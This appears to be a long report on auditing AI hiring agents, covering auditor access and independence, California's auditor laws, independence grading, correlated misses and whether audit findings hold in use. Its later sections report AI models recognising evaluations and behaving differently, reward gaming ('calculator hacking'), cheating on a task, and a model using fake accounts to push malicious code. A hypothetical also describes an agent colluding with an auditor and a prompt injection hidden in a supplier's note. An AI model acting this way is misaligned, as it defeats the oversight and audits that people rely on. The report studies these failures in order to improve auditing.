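At FlashProve's rate, one run of 200,000 tokens on a model with 32 billion parameters would take about an hour, so a test with 400 runs would take about 17 days on one machine. The actual time would be longer, because the rate comes from texts of about 1,000 tokens and longer texts need more work per token.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a much faster check, which takes milliseconds, but each proof discloses some of the model's weights. All these methods prove what a model computed, but not that the hiring agent's search tool returned every suitable candidate, so an auditor would still need the search records.

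### Who can open up the hiring agent

An employer can have the hiring agent tested without any special help from the vendor or the model's developer. It can give the auditor its applicants' records to calculate impact ratios for every stage the employer can see. If the vendor's terms allow it, the auditor can also run pairs of invented CVs through the employer's account. An outsider with no help from the employer, vendor or developer can still send the employer invented applications, but will learn only which ones got a reply.

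The vendor can supply most of the rest, including the full list of candidates that each search returned. It can also set up a separate copy of the agent, with a frozen database and an empty memory, where the auditor can switch each bias control on and off. For a bias audit, this copy would usually be more useful than the model's weights, because the auditor can run as many tests as the budget allows and find the stage where a gap arises.

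Only the model's developer can give an auditor access to the training data and, if the model is closed, to its weights, token probabilities and full chains of thought. A vendor that uses an open-weight model can give the auditor the weights itself, although the training data may remain secret.

If the developer refuses access to the training data and the model's internals, the auditor can still report how the agent treats each group and whether changing a name changes the result. But the auditor cannot trace a bias to the model's training, or use the internals to look for biases that nobody thought to test for. The developer could narrow this gap without releasing the data or the model by running the auditor's tests on its own computers and returning the totals.

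## Who can audit, and what makes an auditor independent

An auditor with full access to the hiring agent can still reach the wrong verdict because they misread the evidence or don't want to upset the company paying them. What an audit can achieve depends on the auditor's competence, independence and legal authority. Competence is the ability to run suitable tests and interpret the results. Independence is freedom from ties and interests that could influence the opinion. Legal authority is the power to demand access or to give an opinion legal consequences.

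Few auditors are competent, independent and able to get the records they need. A university researcher who tests a hiring agent with invented CVs may be competent and independent but can't make the vendor open its records. A regulator may be able to demand the records but have no staff who can interpret them.

### What each kind of auditor can offer

| Kind of auditor | Competence | Independence | Legal authority |
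|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firms | Strong on evidence and company controls; knowledge of AI varies | The auditee usually pays, under professional rules on conflicts | A licence to sign certain opinions, but no right of entry without a contract |
| Certification bodies | Trained to check an organisation against a standard | The auditee usually pays, under rules on impartiality | They can refuse a certificate, which has legal force only where a law requires one |
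| Specialist bias auditors | Strong on comparing groups | The auditee usually pays, and a small firm may depend on a few clients | Some laws require an audit of this kind, as New York City's does |
| AI evaluation groups | Strong on how models behave | Many rely on developers for access and computing power | None |
| Academics | Strong on research methods | Usually free to publish, though some rely on a company for data | None |
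| Journalists | Good at finding documents and affected people; may need technical help | No payment from the auditee | None, beyond the public's right to request official records |
| Regulators | Often short of technical staff | No payment from the auditee, but exposed to politics | They can investigate and impose penalties |

Individual auditors can differ a lot from these generalisations. METR took no payment for its inquiry at OpenAI but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. The researchers who studied pymetrics needed its records, but their agreement gave the company no veto.

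Desai (2026), who heads Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance, argues in *Schellman CEO* that no single profession has all the necessary skills. Desai writes that technical evaluators understand models and attacks, while assurance professionals know how to examine governance, controls and evidence. For the hiring agent, a sensible team would include someone who can run counterfactual tests, someone who can check where the records came from, and a lawyer who knows discrimination law.

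Long experience of auditing doesn't guarantee competence with AI. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a review of the automated tools that the six largest UK accounting firms use in their audits. The Financial Reporting Council, the UK's audit regulator, carried out the review and found that none of the firms formally monitored how the tools affected audit quality.

### California's register of AI auditors

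California enacted two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The state's Government Operations Agency must open it by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law.

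The registration law would probably cover an audit of the hiring vendor's controls for compliance with California's discrimination law, but it would not cover an audit for New York City's law. A researcher who sends the agent invented CVs on their own initiative would probably not need to register, because the registration law defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system "on behalf of a third party".

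To register, an auditor has to supply contact details, any certifications, a list of the laws it audits under, and a description of its procedures, including the basis for any claim that they are accurate. Registration doesn't test competence, and the agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement. The people assigned to an audit must have the necessary skills between them, but the law doesn't provide for anyone to check this before they start.

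Under the conflict-of-interest rules, an auditor may not audit a system it helped to design, build or run, or have any interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable payment for the audit doesn't count as such an interest. An individual may not seek or accept a job with the auditee while working on the audit. An auditor also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a material role at the auditee in the matter under audit.

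So an engineer who built the vendor's ranking filter last spring could not audit it this autumn, but the vendor could hire the auditor's lead tester the day after the audit ended. According to CalMatters, an earlier version of the bill would have made auditors wait 12 months before taking such a job.

The report must describe the audit's scope, its results and their basis, possible remedies for each deficiency, and the audit's limitations, including any material gaps in access. The auditor must sign and date a statement that the audit followed the law. The auditor gives the report to the auditee, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it, so a rejected applicant may never see it.

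Licensed accountants and their firms must still register, but the law treats them as meeting its rules on reports and independence if they follow their profession's own standards. This exemption avoids duplicating the profession's detailed rules. But it also covers the rule on skills, so an accounting firm's knowledge of AI is judged by its profession's general standard of competence. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which then investigates.

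The agency may investigate other auditors when someone reports a violation, and may remove them from the register or refer the case to the Attorney General. New York City relied on complaints and received only two in two years. California's system could do better because the law protects an auditor's employees who report misconduct, and they are more likely than job applicants to know about it.

### Designated verification organisations

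The other Californian law, Senate Bill 813, gives some auditors official recognition for their expertise (text in CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). By 1 January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must publish its criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". It must consider whether a candidate can assess an AI system's risks, employs people with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest, and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. It must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation.

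A designated organisation may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the results. It must report each year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any changes in its funding that affect its independence.

Nobody has to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit to develop or use an AI system. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the framework as voluntary. Earlier drafts of the law gave companies a strong reason to take part. If a certified system caused injury or damage, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, unless the claimant proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but doesn't decide it. The change gives companies less reason to get audited,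 but also less reason to look for a lenient auditor.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, developers of the most capable models are to have four layers of protection:

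1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended;
2. an internal team that checks those controls;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalising industry self-regulation, with a vague reference to possible future laws.

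Desai objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both keep the promise through audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls, or agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks. The objection is sound, though Desai's firm would gain from stricter requirements. California's two laws address all three questions, at least in outline.

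The companies have since agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, with no deadline for finishing an audit. The companies' minimum internal standards for technical safety controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so some auditors may start work before the company has settled the standards they are supposed to check.

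These auditors will look at dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and the accord's four layers don't mention unfair treatment of job applicants. But almost all prominent agents run on models made by three of the companies. If those companies' auditors get access to the models' training data and internals, they could in principle answer questions that the auditor of a hiring agent can't, though the companies would have to agree to add those questions to the audits' scope.

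A federal law might settle who counts as independent. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from Rep. Obernolte's office dated 2 June 2026, has a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protections, but the draft has no legal force.

### International certification and the EU's rules

A vendor may offer an ISO certificate as proof of an independent audit. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for AI management systems, meaning an organisation's policies, responsibilities and procedures for managing its use of AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify organisations against that standard, so it helps a buyer judge whether the certifier was competent and impartial. But the certificate covers how the vendor manages AI, not how its agent treats applicants.

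In the EU, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before it goes on sale. Article 43 of the AI Act determines who carries it out. For most high-risk uses the Act lists, including hiring, the provider assesses its own system under a procedure called internal control. The main exception is biometric systems, such as face recognition, whose providers need a notified body unless they have followed approved standards in full. AI in products that already need safety approval goes through the product's existing procedure, which may involve a notified body.

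So the vendor of the hiring agent will be able to declare, without using an outside auditor, that its agent meets the Act's requirements. Even this declaration isn't required yet, because the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for the listed uses to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Until then, an employer in the EU that wants an outside opinion has to obtain it by contract.

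### Who should choose and pay the auditor

In most audits of algorithms, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. This puts the cost on the company that profits from the system and lets audits start before any law requires them, but it also gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. California's ban on payment by results, which applies only to designated organisations, doesn't remove that reason, because the auditor may still hope to be hired again.

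Suppose a vendor pays an auditor $50,000 a year, and the auditor hopes to keep the contract for another five years. If an unfavourable opinion raises the chance of losing the client from 10% to 50%, it costs the auditor an expected $100,000 (0.4 × $250,000). That is twice the annual fee, even though the fee doesn't depend on the result. A fixed term that the vendor can't end early would reduce this pressure, as would requiring the vendor to change auditors every few years.

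A regulator could instead appoint the auditor and charge the vendor. The auditor would have less reason to please the vendor, and the regulator could use its legal powers to secure access. But the regulator would need staff who can recognise a competent auditor, and DCWP, which enforces New York City's law, has acknowledged that it isn't an expert in AI. An appointed firm may also want consulting work from the same vendors later. The check on Meta's housing adverts used a compromise, in which Meta proposed the auditor and the Justice Department had to approve the choice.

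An insurer could also audit an agent. A company that insures employers against discrimination claims loses money if it underestimates the agent's bias, so it has a reason to want an accurate audit. But it needs to predict claims, which isn't the same as measuring unfairness. If an agent wrongly rejects 500 older applicants and only two sue, the other 498 cost the insurer nothing. The insurer might also raise the employer's premium and keep the findings to itself.

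Bias auditors would be best protected from vendor pressure if a competent regulator appointed them. Where no such regulator exists, it is acceptable for the vendor to pay the auditor if the contract has a fixed term, the auditor discloses its other work for the vendor, and the vendor can't stop publication. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes further safeguards for auditors of the largest developers.

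### Grading independence

When auditors use AI, their independence can depend on which model they use, as well as on money and employment. An outside firm might read the hiring agent's traces with the same language model the agent runs on. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore grade an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three scales.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the agent | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed |
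|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | The same model version, instructions, guardrails, tools and hosting | The agent, which wrote the account itself |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation and reporting line | Tools, guardrails or hosting, with a different version of the model | The operator or provider, which keeps the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee hires and pays | At most a cloud service, with a different model family, vendor and tools | Only a provider that invents a record before sealing it |
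| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator or insurer, that appoints and pays the auditor and can enforce access | No trained components, or the auditor uses fixed checks that anyone can rerun | Only someone who breaks into the secure hardware that produced the record |

Grade 2 on evidence requires the agent's operator to sign each record and an outside witness to hold a hash of the log, so that any later change would be detectable. Grade 3 also requires the agent to run in a secure enclave, which proves what program produced the record. If either side won't reveal which AI components it uses, the audit gets at most 1 on the middle scale. A named human must issue the opinion, whatever the AI contributed.

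The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An audit gets 0 if the auditor uses the agent's model to review the agent's own account of what it did, even if a regulator appointed the auditor.

METR's inquiry at OpenAI would get a grade of 1 at most, because OpenAI kept the logs and the investigators relied heavily on one of the company's models to read them. The investigators' check of the transcripts against the message board was useful, but the grades don't reflect it.

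The grades can be hard to assign. Ghanem and Al-Bander give the EU's notified bodies a 3 for control of the auditor, but a 2 seems closer, because a provider can choose its notified body and pays for the assessment. New York City's definition of an independent auditor and the impartiality rules in ISO/IEC 42006 concern only who controls the auditor.

Whether an auditor uses AI related to the agent's matters more for some parts of a bias audit than for others. Calculating an impact ratio in a spreadsheet involves no shared AI, but asking a language model whether a rejection was reasonable may involve a model closely related to the agent's. Language models tend to favor text similar to what they would write, so a model from the agent's own family might rate the agent's justifications too highly.

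### Why two checks can miss the same fault

Suppose the agent misses a certain kind of fault with probability *p*₁ and an AI auditor misses it with probability *p*₂. If their misses are statistically independent, the chance that both miss it is *p*₁*p*₂. If each probability is 10%, that chance is 1%.

To allow for related misses, give each of them a score of 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The average of the two scores multiplied together is the chance that both miss. Subtracting *p*₁*p*₂ from this gives the covariance, which measures how far the misses go together. The correlation *ρ* is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a score that is 1 with probability *p* is √[*p*(1 − *p*)]. Rearranging gives

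chance that both miss = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

If an agent and its auditor each have a 10% chance of missing a problem, and their misses are uncorrelated, the chance that both miss it is 1%. A correlation of 0.5 raises that chance to 5.5%. A correlation of 1 raises it to 10%, the agent's own miss rate, so the auditor catches nothing that the agent missed.

Hiring more auditors of the same kind helps only up to a point. Suppose *n* auditors have the same miss rate, and every pair has correlation *ρ*. If one auditor's score has variance *v*, the total of all their scores has variance *nv* + *n*(*n* − 1)*ρv*, because each auditor's score also varies with those of the other *n* − 1. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average score, which is

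*v*[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*] / *n*.

For independent auditors, it would be *v* divided by their number. Setting the two equal shows how many independent auditors the group is worth:

effective number = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*].

The same adjustment applies to repeated runs of one CV. With a correlation of 0.5, ten auditors provide as much information as about 1.8 independent auditors, and no number of them can provide more than two independent auditors would.

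Real correlations may be of this size even between models from different companies. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), in which nine language models from seven families judged other models' outputs. Together, the nine provided about as much information as two independent judges would, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. This figure is only a rough guide for audits, because judging outputs is a different task.

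Two auditors with nothing in common can miss the same fault because it is hard to see, so correlated misses don't prove that shared components are the cause. Taiko Toeda, who replicated the paper's calculations, pointed out that results for pairs of reviewers can't distinguish the two explanations. In one example, two reviewers both miss about 4.9% of faults under either explanation. With nine reviewers, all nine miss 4.6% if the cause is a shared blind spot, but only 0.9% if some faults are harder to see than others. An auditor would need results from at least three reviewers to tell which explanation is right.

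### A procurement agent under three kinds of audit

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply their grades to a hypothetical agent that matches invoices with purchase orders and delivery records and flags mismatches. They consider four faults: a supplier hides an instruction in a note that stops the agent from flagging a problem, a supplier sends a duplicate invoice with altered payment details, an operator changes the agent's log afterwards, and the agent secretly coordinates with an auditing agent to suppress a finding.

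They compare three audits:

- Self-review, where the agent writes a monthly report on its own work. The grades are 0, 0 and 0.
- Internal audit, where another team in the company uses a second agent from the same model family to check the provider's logs. The grades are 1, 0 and 1, so the overall grade is 0.
- External audit, where an outside firm uses another vendor's model and a fixed program for matching invoices, and works from records that a secure enclave produced. The grades are 2, 3 and 3, so the overall grade is 2.

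The paper then calculates the chance that each audit finds and reports a fault the agent has missed.

| Fault | Self-review | Internal audit | External audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | 0% | 5.9% | 77.3% |
| Duplicate invoice | 0% | 5.9% | 90.0% |
| Altered log | 0% | 0% | 90.0% |
| Secret coordination | 0% | 0% | 77.3% |

The calculation uses a method from reliability engineering, which divides a reviewer's misses into those with a shared cause and the rest. Suppose there are 1,000 faults and the agent misses 100. For the internal audit, the paper assumes that 90 of those misses have a cause that the auditing agent shares, so the auditing agent misses them too. It catches nearly all of the other ten, about 9.9 on average. The paper also assumes that an internal team reports only 60% of what it finds, so the team reports about 5.9% of the agent's misses (0.6 × 9.9%).

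For the external audit, the paper assumes that only five of the 100 misses have a shared cause. It also assumes that the auditor's model misses about 9.5% of the other 95, so the model catches about 86. At a 15% miss rate, it would catch about 81. The outside firm reports 90% of what it finds, so 77.3% of the original misses are reported. The fixed program always catches the duplicate invoice and the sealed log always reveals the alteration, so only the firm's 90% reporting rate limits the results for those two cases.

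The internal audit's zeros come instead from the paper's assumption that an auditor can detect an altered log or secret coordination only with tamper-evident records, which the internal audit doesn't have.

All these percentages are calculated from assumed numbers, not measured in real audits. Under other plausible assumptions, the internal audit's 5.9% could range from 2.0% to 15.7%. The external audit's 77.3% falls to 45.8% if its model shares as many blind spots with the agent as the judging experiment suggests. The calculation also leaves out any testing by the human auditors, and it ignores false alarms, so an auditor that flagged every invoice would appear to do very well.

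The paper's model is more useful for comparing changes to an audit. If a regulator appointed the external auditor and nothing else changed, the lowest of the four results would rise from 77.3% to 85.9%, only because the paper assumes that such an auditor reports everything. For an outside firm that used the agent's own model family, the lowest result would be 8.9%, even with tamper-evident records. For an internal team that used different AI and took its records from a secure enclave, it would be 51.6%. On these assumptions, a company that already has an internal team would gain more by changing the team's AI and records than by replacing it with an outside firm that uses the agent's model family.

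### Objections to counting only the lowest grade

The case for using the lowest grade is that someone who wants an undeserved pass has to defeat only one safeguard, and high grades on the others don't make up for it. An auditor under the company's control may approve anything, an auditor with the agent's blind spots will miss what the agent misses, and altered logs can support any conclusion.

That argument depends on the assumption that somebody is trying to cheat. If nobody is, a weak grade may do no harm. A log that the vendor could have altered but didn't is still accurate, and an auditor can often learn a lot from it.

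The three scales also have no common unit, so a 2 for control of the auditor may not be worth as much as a 2 for evidence. If the paper had divided one scale into five levels instead of four, some audits would get a different overall grade even though the auditors had worked in the same way.

Auditors with the lowest grade also differ widely in which faults they find and report. The internal team with different AI gets 1 overall because it belongs to the company. A regulator-appointed auditor with different AI also gets 1 if it has only the provider's logs. In the paper's model, the internal team has at least a 51.6% chance of finding and reporting each of the four faults. The regulator's auditor has a higher chance than the internal team with the hidden instruction (85.9%) and the duplicate invoice (100%), but it can't detect the other two faults.

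A minimum grade can exclude the better audit. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest a grade of at least 2 on every scale for high-risk systems. An audit that just meets this minimum has a lowest result of 45.8%, which is below the internal team's, even though the internal team fails the requirement. They accept this objection and call their minimum grades placeholders until someone measures how well audits work.

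Across all 64 possible sets of grades, averaging the three grades overstated the protection against the worst fault in 92.2% of cases, compared with 26.6% for taking the lowest grade and 15.6% for multiplying the grades. Multiplying understated the protection more often than taking the lowest grade did. These results are a good reason not to average, though they depend on the same assumed model. They don't show that the lowest grade is the best choice.

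They keep the lowest grade mainly because it is easy to understand and draws attention to the weakest part of an audit, but they require the auditor to publish all three grades. An employer choosing between two audits of the hiring agent could then see whether each audit's weakness was the auditor's funding, its AI or its records, and decide which weakness would be easiest to fix.

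## Whether audit findings hold once the agent is in use

Even with full access to a hiring agent, an independent auditor tests one configuration of it, including the model version, instructions, tools, memory and settings, on certain cases at a certain time. If an audit in March found that the agent shortlisted men and women for accounting jobs at similar rates, it does not show whether the agent will do so when an employer uses it to recruit nurses in October.

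An audit finding can stop applying in four ways:

- Someone changes the model, the instructions or the tools.
- The agent's memory and the data it retrieves build up, even if nobody changes its design.
- The agent meets users or other agents unlike those in the test cases.
- The model recognises a test and behaves differently because of it.

Changes, memory and new users can make a correct finding out of date. Test awareness can mean that the finding never described ordinary use.

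### What 300 clean runs establish

Suppose the auditor runs the agent on 300 applications and looks for a failure that is visible in a single run, such as rejecting someone explicitly for being too old. The auditor finds none. If the agent fails in a share *p* of runs, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^300. The highest failure rate that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean result is given by

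(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

If an agent completes 300 test runs without a failure, the auditor can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 1%. If the agent then makes 50,000 decisions a month across all the vendor's customers, it could fail in as many as 500 of those decisions, though the true number may be zero.

If an audit finds no failures, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about three divided by the number of runs. Lowering that limit to 0.1%, or 50 of the agent's 50,000 monthly decisions, takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, OpenAI researchers Sheahan and Carroll (2026) use the same calculation to show that 100,000 conversations have a 95% chance of including at least one failure if the true rate is 0.003%.

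The limit is much higher for small groups. If 18 of the 300 applicants are over 55, the agent could be failing up to about 15% of applicants in that group. The calculation also assumes that the auditor notices every failure. If the auditor notices only half, the limit for the whole sample doubles to 2%.

Applying the results of the 300 runs to the 50,000 decisions requires four more assumptions. The agent must stay the same, each run must have the same chance of failure regardless of the others, the test cases must be a random sample of real ones, and the agent must behave the same whether or not someone is testing it.

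### How changes, memory and new users break the calculation

When the developer replaces the model, the agent tested in the 300 runs no longer exists. Spreading the runs over several versions doesn't solve this, because with 100 clean runs on each of three versions, the limit for any one of them is about 3%. A new version can also fail in a way nobody has seen before. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 made superficial web searches as if the search tool were a calculator, a new behavior the company calls "calculator hacking". Tests of its predecessor could not have shown how often GPT-5.1 would do this.

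When an agent has memory, auditors can't assume that every run has the same chance of failure. An auditor may clear the memory before each run to make a counterfactual test cleaner, but the results then describe a newly installed agent. Suppose the auditor instead copies the agent's memory from 20 recruiters and runs 15 applications with each copy. If a bad note in memory makes the agent fail every time for that recruiter, the 300 runs count as only 20 observations. Even if no run failed, up to about 14% of recruiters could still have such a note in their agent's memory. Running one application with the memory from each of 300 recruiters would lower that limit to 1%.

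The notes can also reinforce themselves. If a recruiter sees few candidates with career gaps, the agent has few chances to learn that the recruiter would have liked one. Vadlamani and colleagues cite research in which feedback between people and AI amplified biases.

When new users arrive, the test cases are no longer a random sample of the real ones. Suppose 5% of applications now come from applicants' own AI agents, and the hiring agent mishandles 30% of these but only 0.1% of the others. It then mishandles about 1.6% of all applications, or 800 of 50,000. An auditor who tested 300 applications written by people would find no failures about three times in four, and would then wrongly conclude that the rate is below 1%. A random sample of 300 current applications would include at least one mishandled application more than 99% of the time.

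### How often models recognise a test

Audits also assume that an agent behaves the same under test as in use. That assumption fails if the agent recognises the test and behaves differently. Extra runs don't help, because they only measure more precisely how the agent behaves under test. The problem is older than language models. Vadlamani and colleagues mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars polluted less under test than on the road. Volkswagen's engineers programmed that difference, but a language model may come to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

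The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that allow AI systems to be monitored are weakening. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The outlet also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

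The 96% figure counts all cases where the model considered that it might be in a test, whether or not it was certain or acted on the thought. The figure also comes only from tests. If the model were equally suspicious during ordinary work, its suspicion wouldn't help it tell tests from ordinary work.

Counting how often a model mentions being tested can also mislead. According to the trade publication Forkast, the evaluation group Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol's output mentioned an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for an earlier version of GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have mentioned them less often.

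*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic also looks inside its models. An investigator uses interpretability tools to examine each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's internal state links its belief that it is being tested to a particular choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. An auditor would need both to correct a finding.

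### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test and still behave exactly as it would outside one. cheema calls this "evaluation invariance", and Anthropic asks for it in its published principles for Claude. Researchers can check for it by changing only what the model believes about the test and comparing the results.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment using a task that offers an obvious way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt included the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment covers a single task, and peralice describes the work, done in a couple of days, as very tentative. But an auditor who tested Fable 5.2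 only with that line in the prompt would badly underestimate how often it cheats without it.

OpenAI's study *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. In these long tasks, an agent came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use. The gaps were largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong idea of what the test was for.

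Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them they were being tested made no significant difference. Telling them the test's true objective moved the success rate substantially in one direction, and telling them a false objective moved it substantially in the other. This may explain peralice's result, because the added line told the model both that it was in a benchmark and that the benchmark measured behaviour.

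So test awareness can make an agent look better or worse than it is, and an auditor can't correct for it by marking every result down. A hiring agent that thinks a pair of matching CVs is a fairness test might treat them more equally than it would treat real applicants, but none of these experiments measured how a model treats job applicants.

Even experts with good access can disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior. In July 2026, during an AISI security test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better in follow-up work. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether they did so because of better training or because they recognized the evaluation.

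*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Based on the incident, AISI's researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. Likewise, an auditor of the hiring agent shouldn't dismiss an age-based rejection because the agent remarked in its trace that the applicant looks invented.

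### Building tests from real use

The simplest way to guard against test awareness is to calculate impact ratios from the hiring agent's past decisions, because the agent made them during ordinary work, without the artificial signs of a test. But past decisions can't show how a new version will behave, and the auditor can't rerun them with one feature of a case changed.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI tried to predict the behaviour of new model versions from real conversations. The researchers took users' conversations with an existing model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model wrote the next reply, and another model checked that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers ran the same checks on the new model's real conversations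 to see how accurate the forecasts were. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

The new models showed signs of test awareness about as often in these simulations as in real use, and far less often than in traditional tests. The simulations correctly predicted whether rates of disallowed content would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate changed by at least half, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

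Predicting the rates themselves was harder. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were on average no more accurate than assuming the rates would stay the same as the previous model's. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which Williams and colleagues expected in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies and found in 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of the large errors arose because the simulation didn't faithfully reproduce the tools and other live conditions. Using older conversations contributed relatively little. An auditor of the hiring agent should therefore put more effort into copying its search tool and database faithfully than into getting last week's applications.

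Outside auditors usually can't see users' conversations with a developer's models. Sheahan and Carroll tested a public substitute, WildChat, which contains a million conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Using about 100,000 of these, they predicted OpenAI models' real rates of misbehaviour to within a factor of about 3.6 on average. Hiding the models' reasoning from the judge raised that factor only to 4.0, which is encouraging for auditors who can't get full chains of thought. But for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools or misreporting finished work, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. Public chats are therefore a poor basis for testing a hiring agent, and the auditor needs traces from the employer or vendor.

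Failures in real use can also become test cases. After several incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks and developed tests from what had gone wrong. The company reports that improving the model's results on those tests led to safer behaviour in use. It recommends that tests match real work in the mix and length of tasks. An auditor could similarly build tests from rejected applicants' complaints, but only if someone has recorded them.

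The auditor can also measure how much the hiring agent's results depend on knowing the test's purpose, by running the same applications with and without a statement of that purpose. If the gap between men and women is one point with the statement and seven points without it, the report should give both figures. If the figures agree, the auditor has some reassurance, but the agent may have recognised both versions as tests.

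### AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents

Vendors may offer a certificate as evidence that an agent remains sound after its first audit. AIUC-1 is a standard for agents, with annual certification and quarterly third-party tests. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, whose author belongs to the consortium behind the standard, it has more than 50 safeguards and the consortium's members include Salesforce, HubSpot, JP Morgan and Oracle. arc42's *AIUC-1* describes AIUC as a commercial initiative of one small company. Salesforce and HubSpot sell agents, so they could seek certification under a standard they help shape.

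*AIUC-1*, an anonymous wiki at ai-era.pages.dev, says that AIUC issues the AIUC-1 certificate based on a technical evaluation, while an accredited auditor collects evidence and reports on it. The wiki lists Schellman as the first accredited auditor, from February 2026. The British standards body BSI also audits governance, policies, processes and operational controls for the certificate, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

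zeno.fm's *AIUC-1*, a podcast with staff from AIUC and Schellman, describes three types of evidence: thousands of simulated attacks, technical controls that reviewers check in the code, and written policies. It also describes a link to insurance through Lloyd's of London, which gives the testers a financial stake in the result, though mainly in failures that lead to claims.

The standard's six domains are data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Their relevance to the three subjects of a fairness audit varies.

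| | What the standard covers | What a fairness auditor would still need to test |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Data leaks and unauthorised training on users' information | Where the model's data came from, whom it represents and what the model learned |
| Decision logic | Audit trails, logging and human oversight | Whether the reasons in the logs caused the decisions |
| Bias controls | Safeguards against discriminatory output | Selection rates and error rates by group, with each control on and off |

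The entry on training data follows *The standard for AI agent security, safety and reliability*, an unofficial guide on aiuc1.pages.dev, and arc42 describes the logging requirements. Fini, a software vendor, places discriminatory output in the safety domain.

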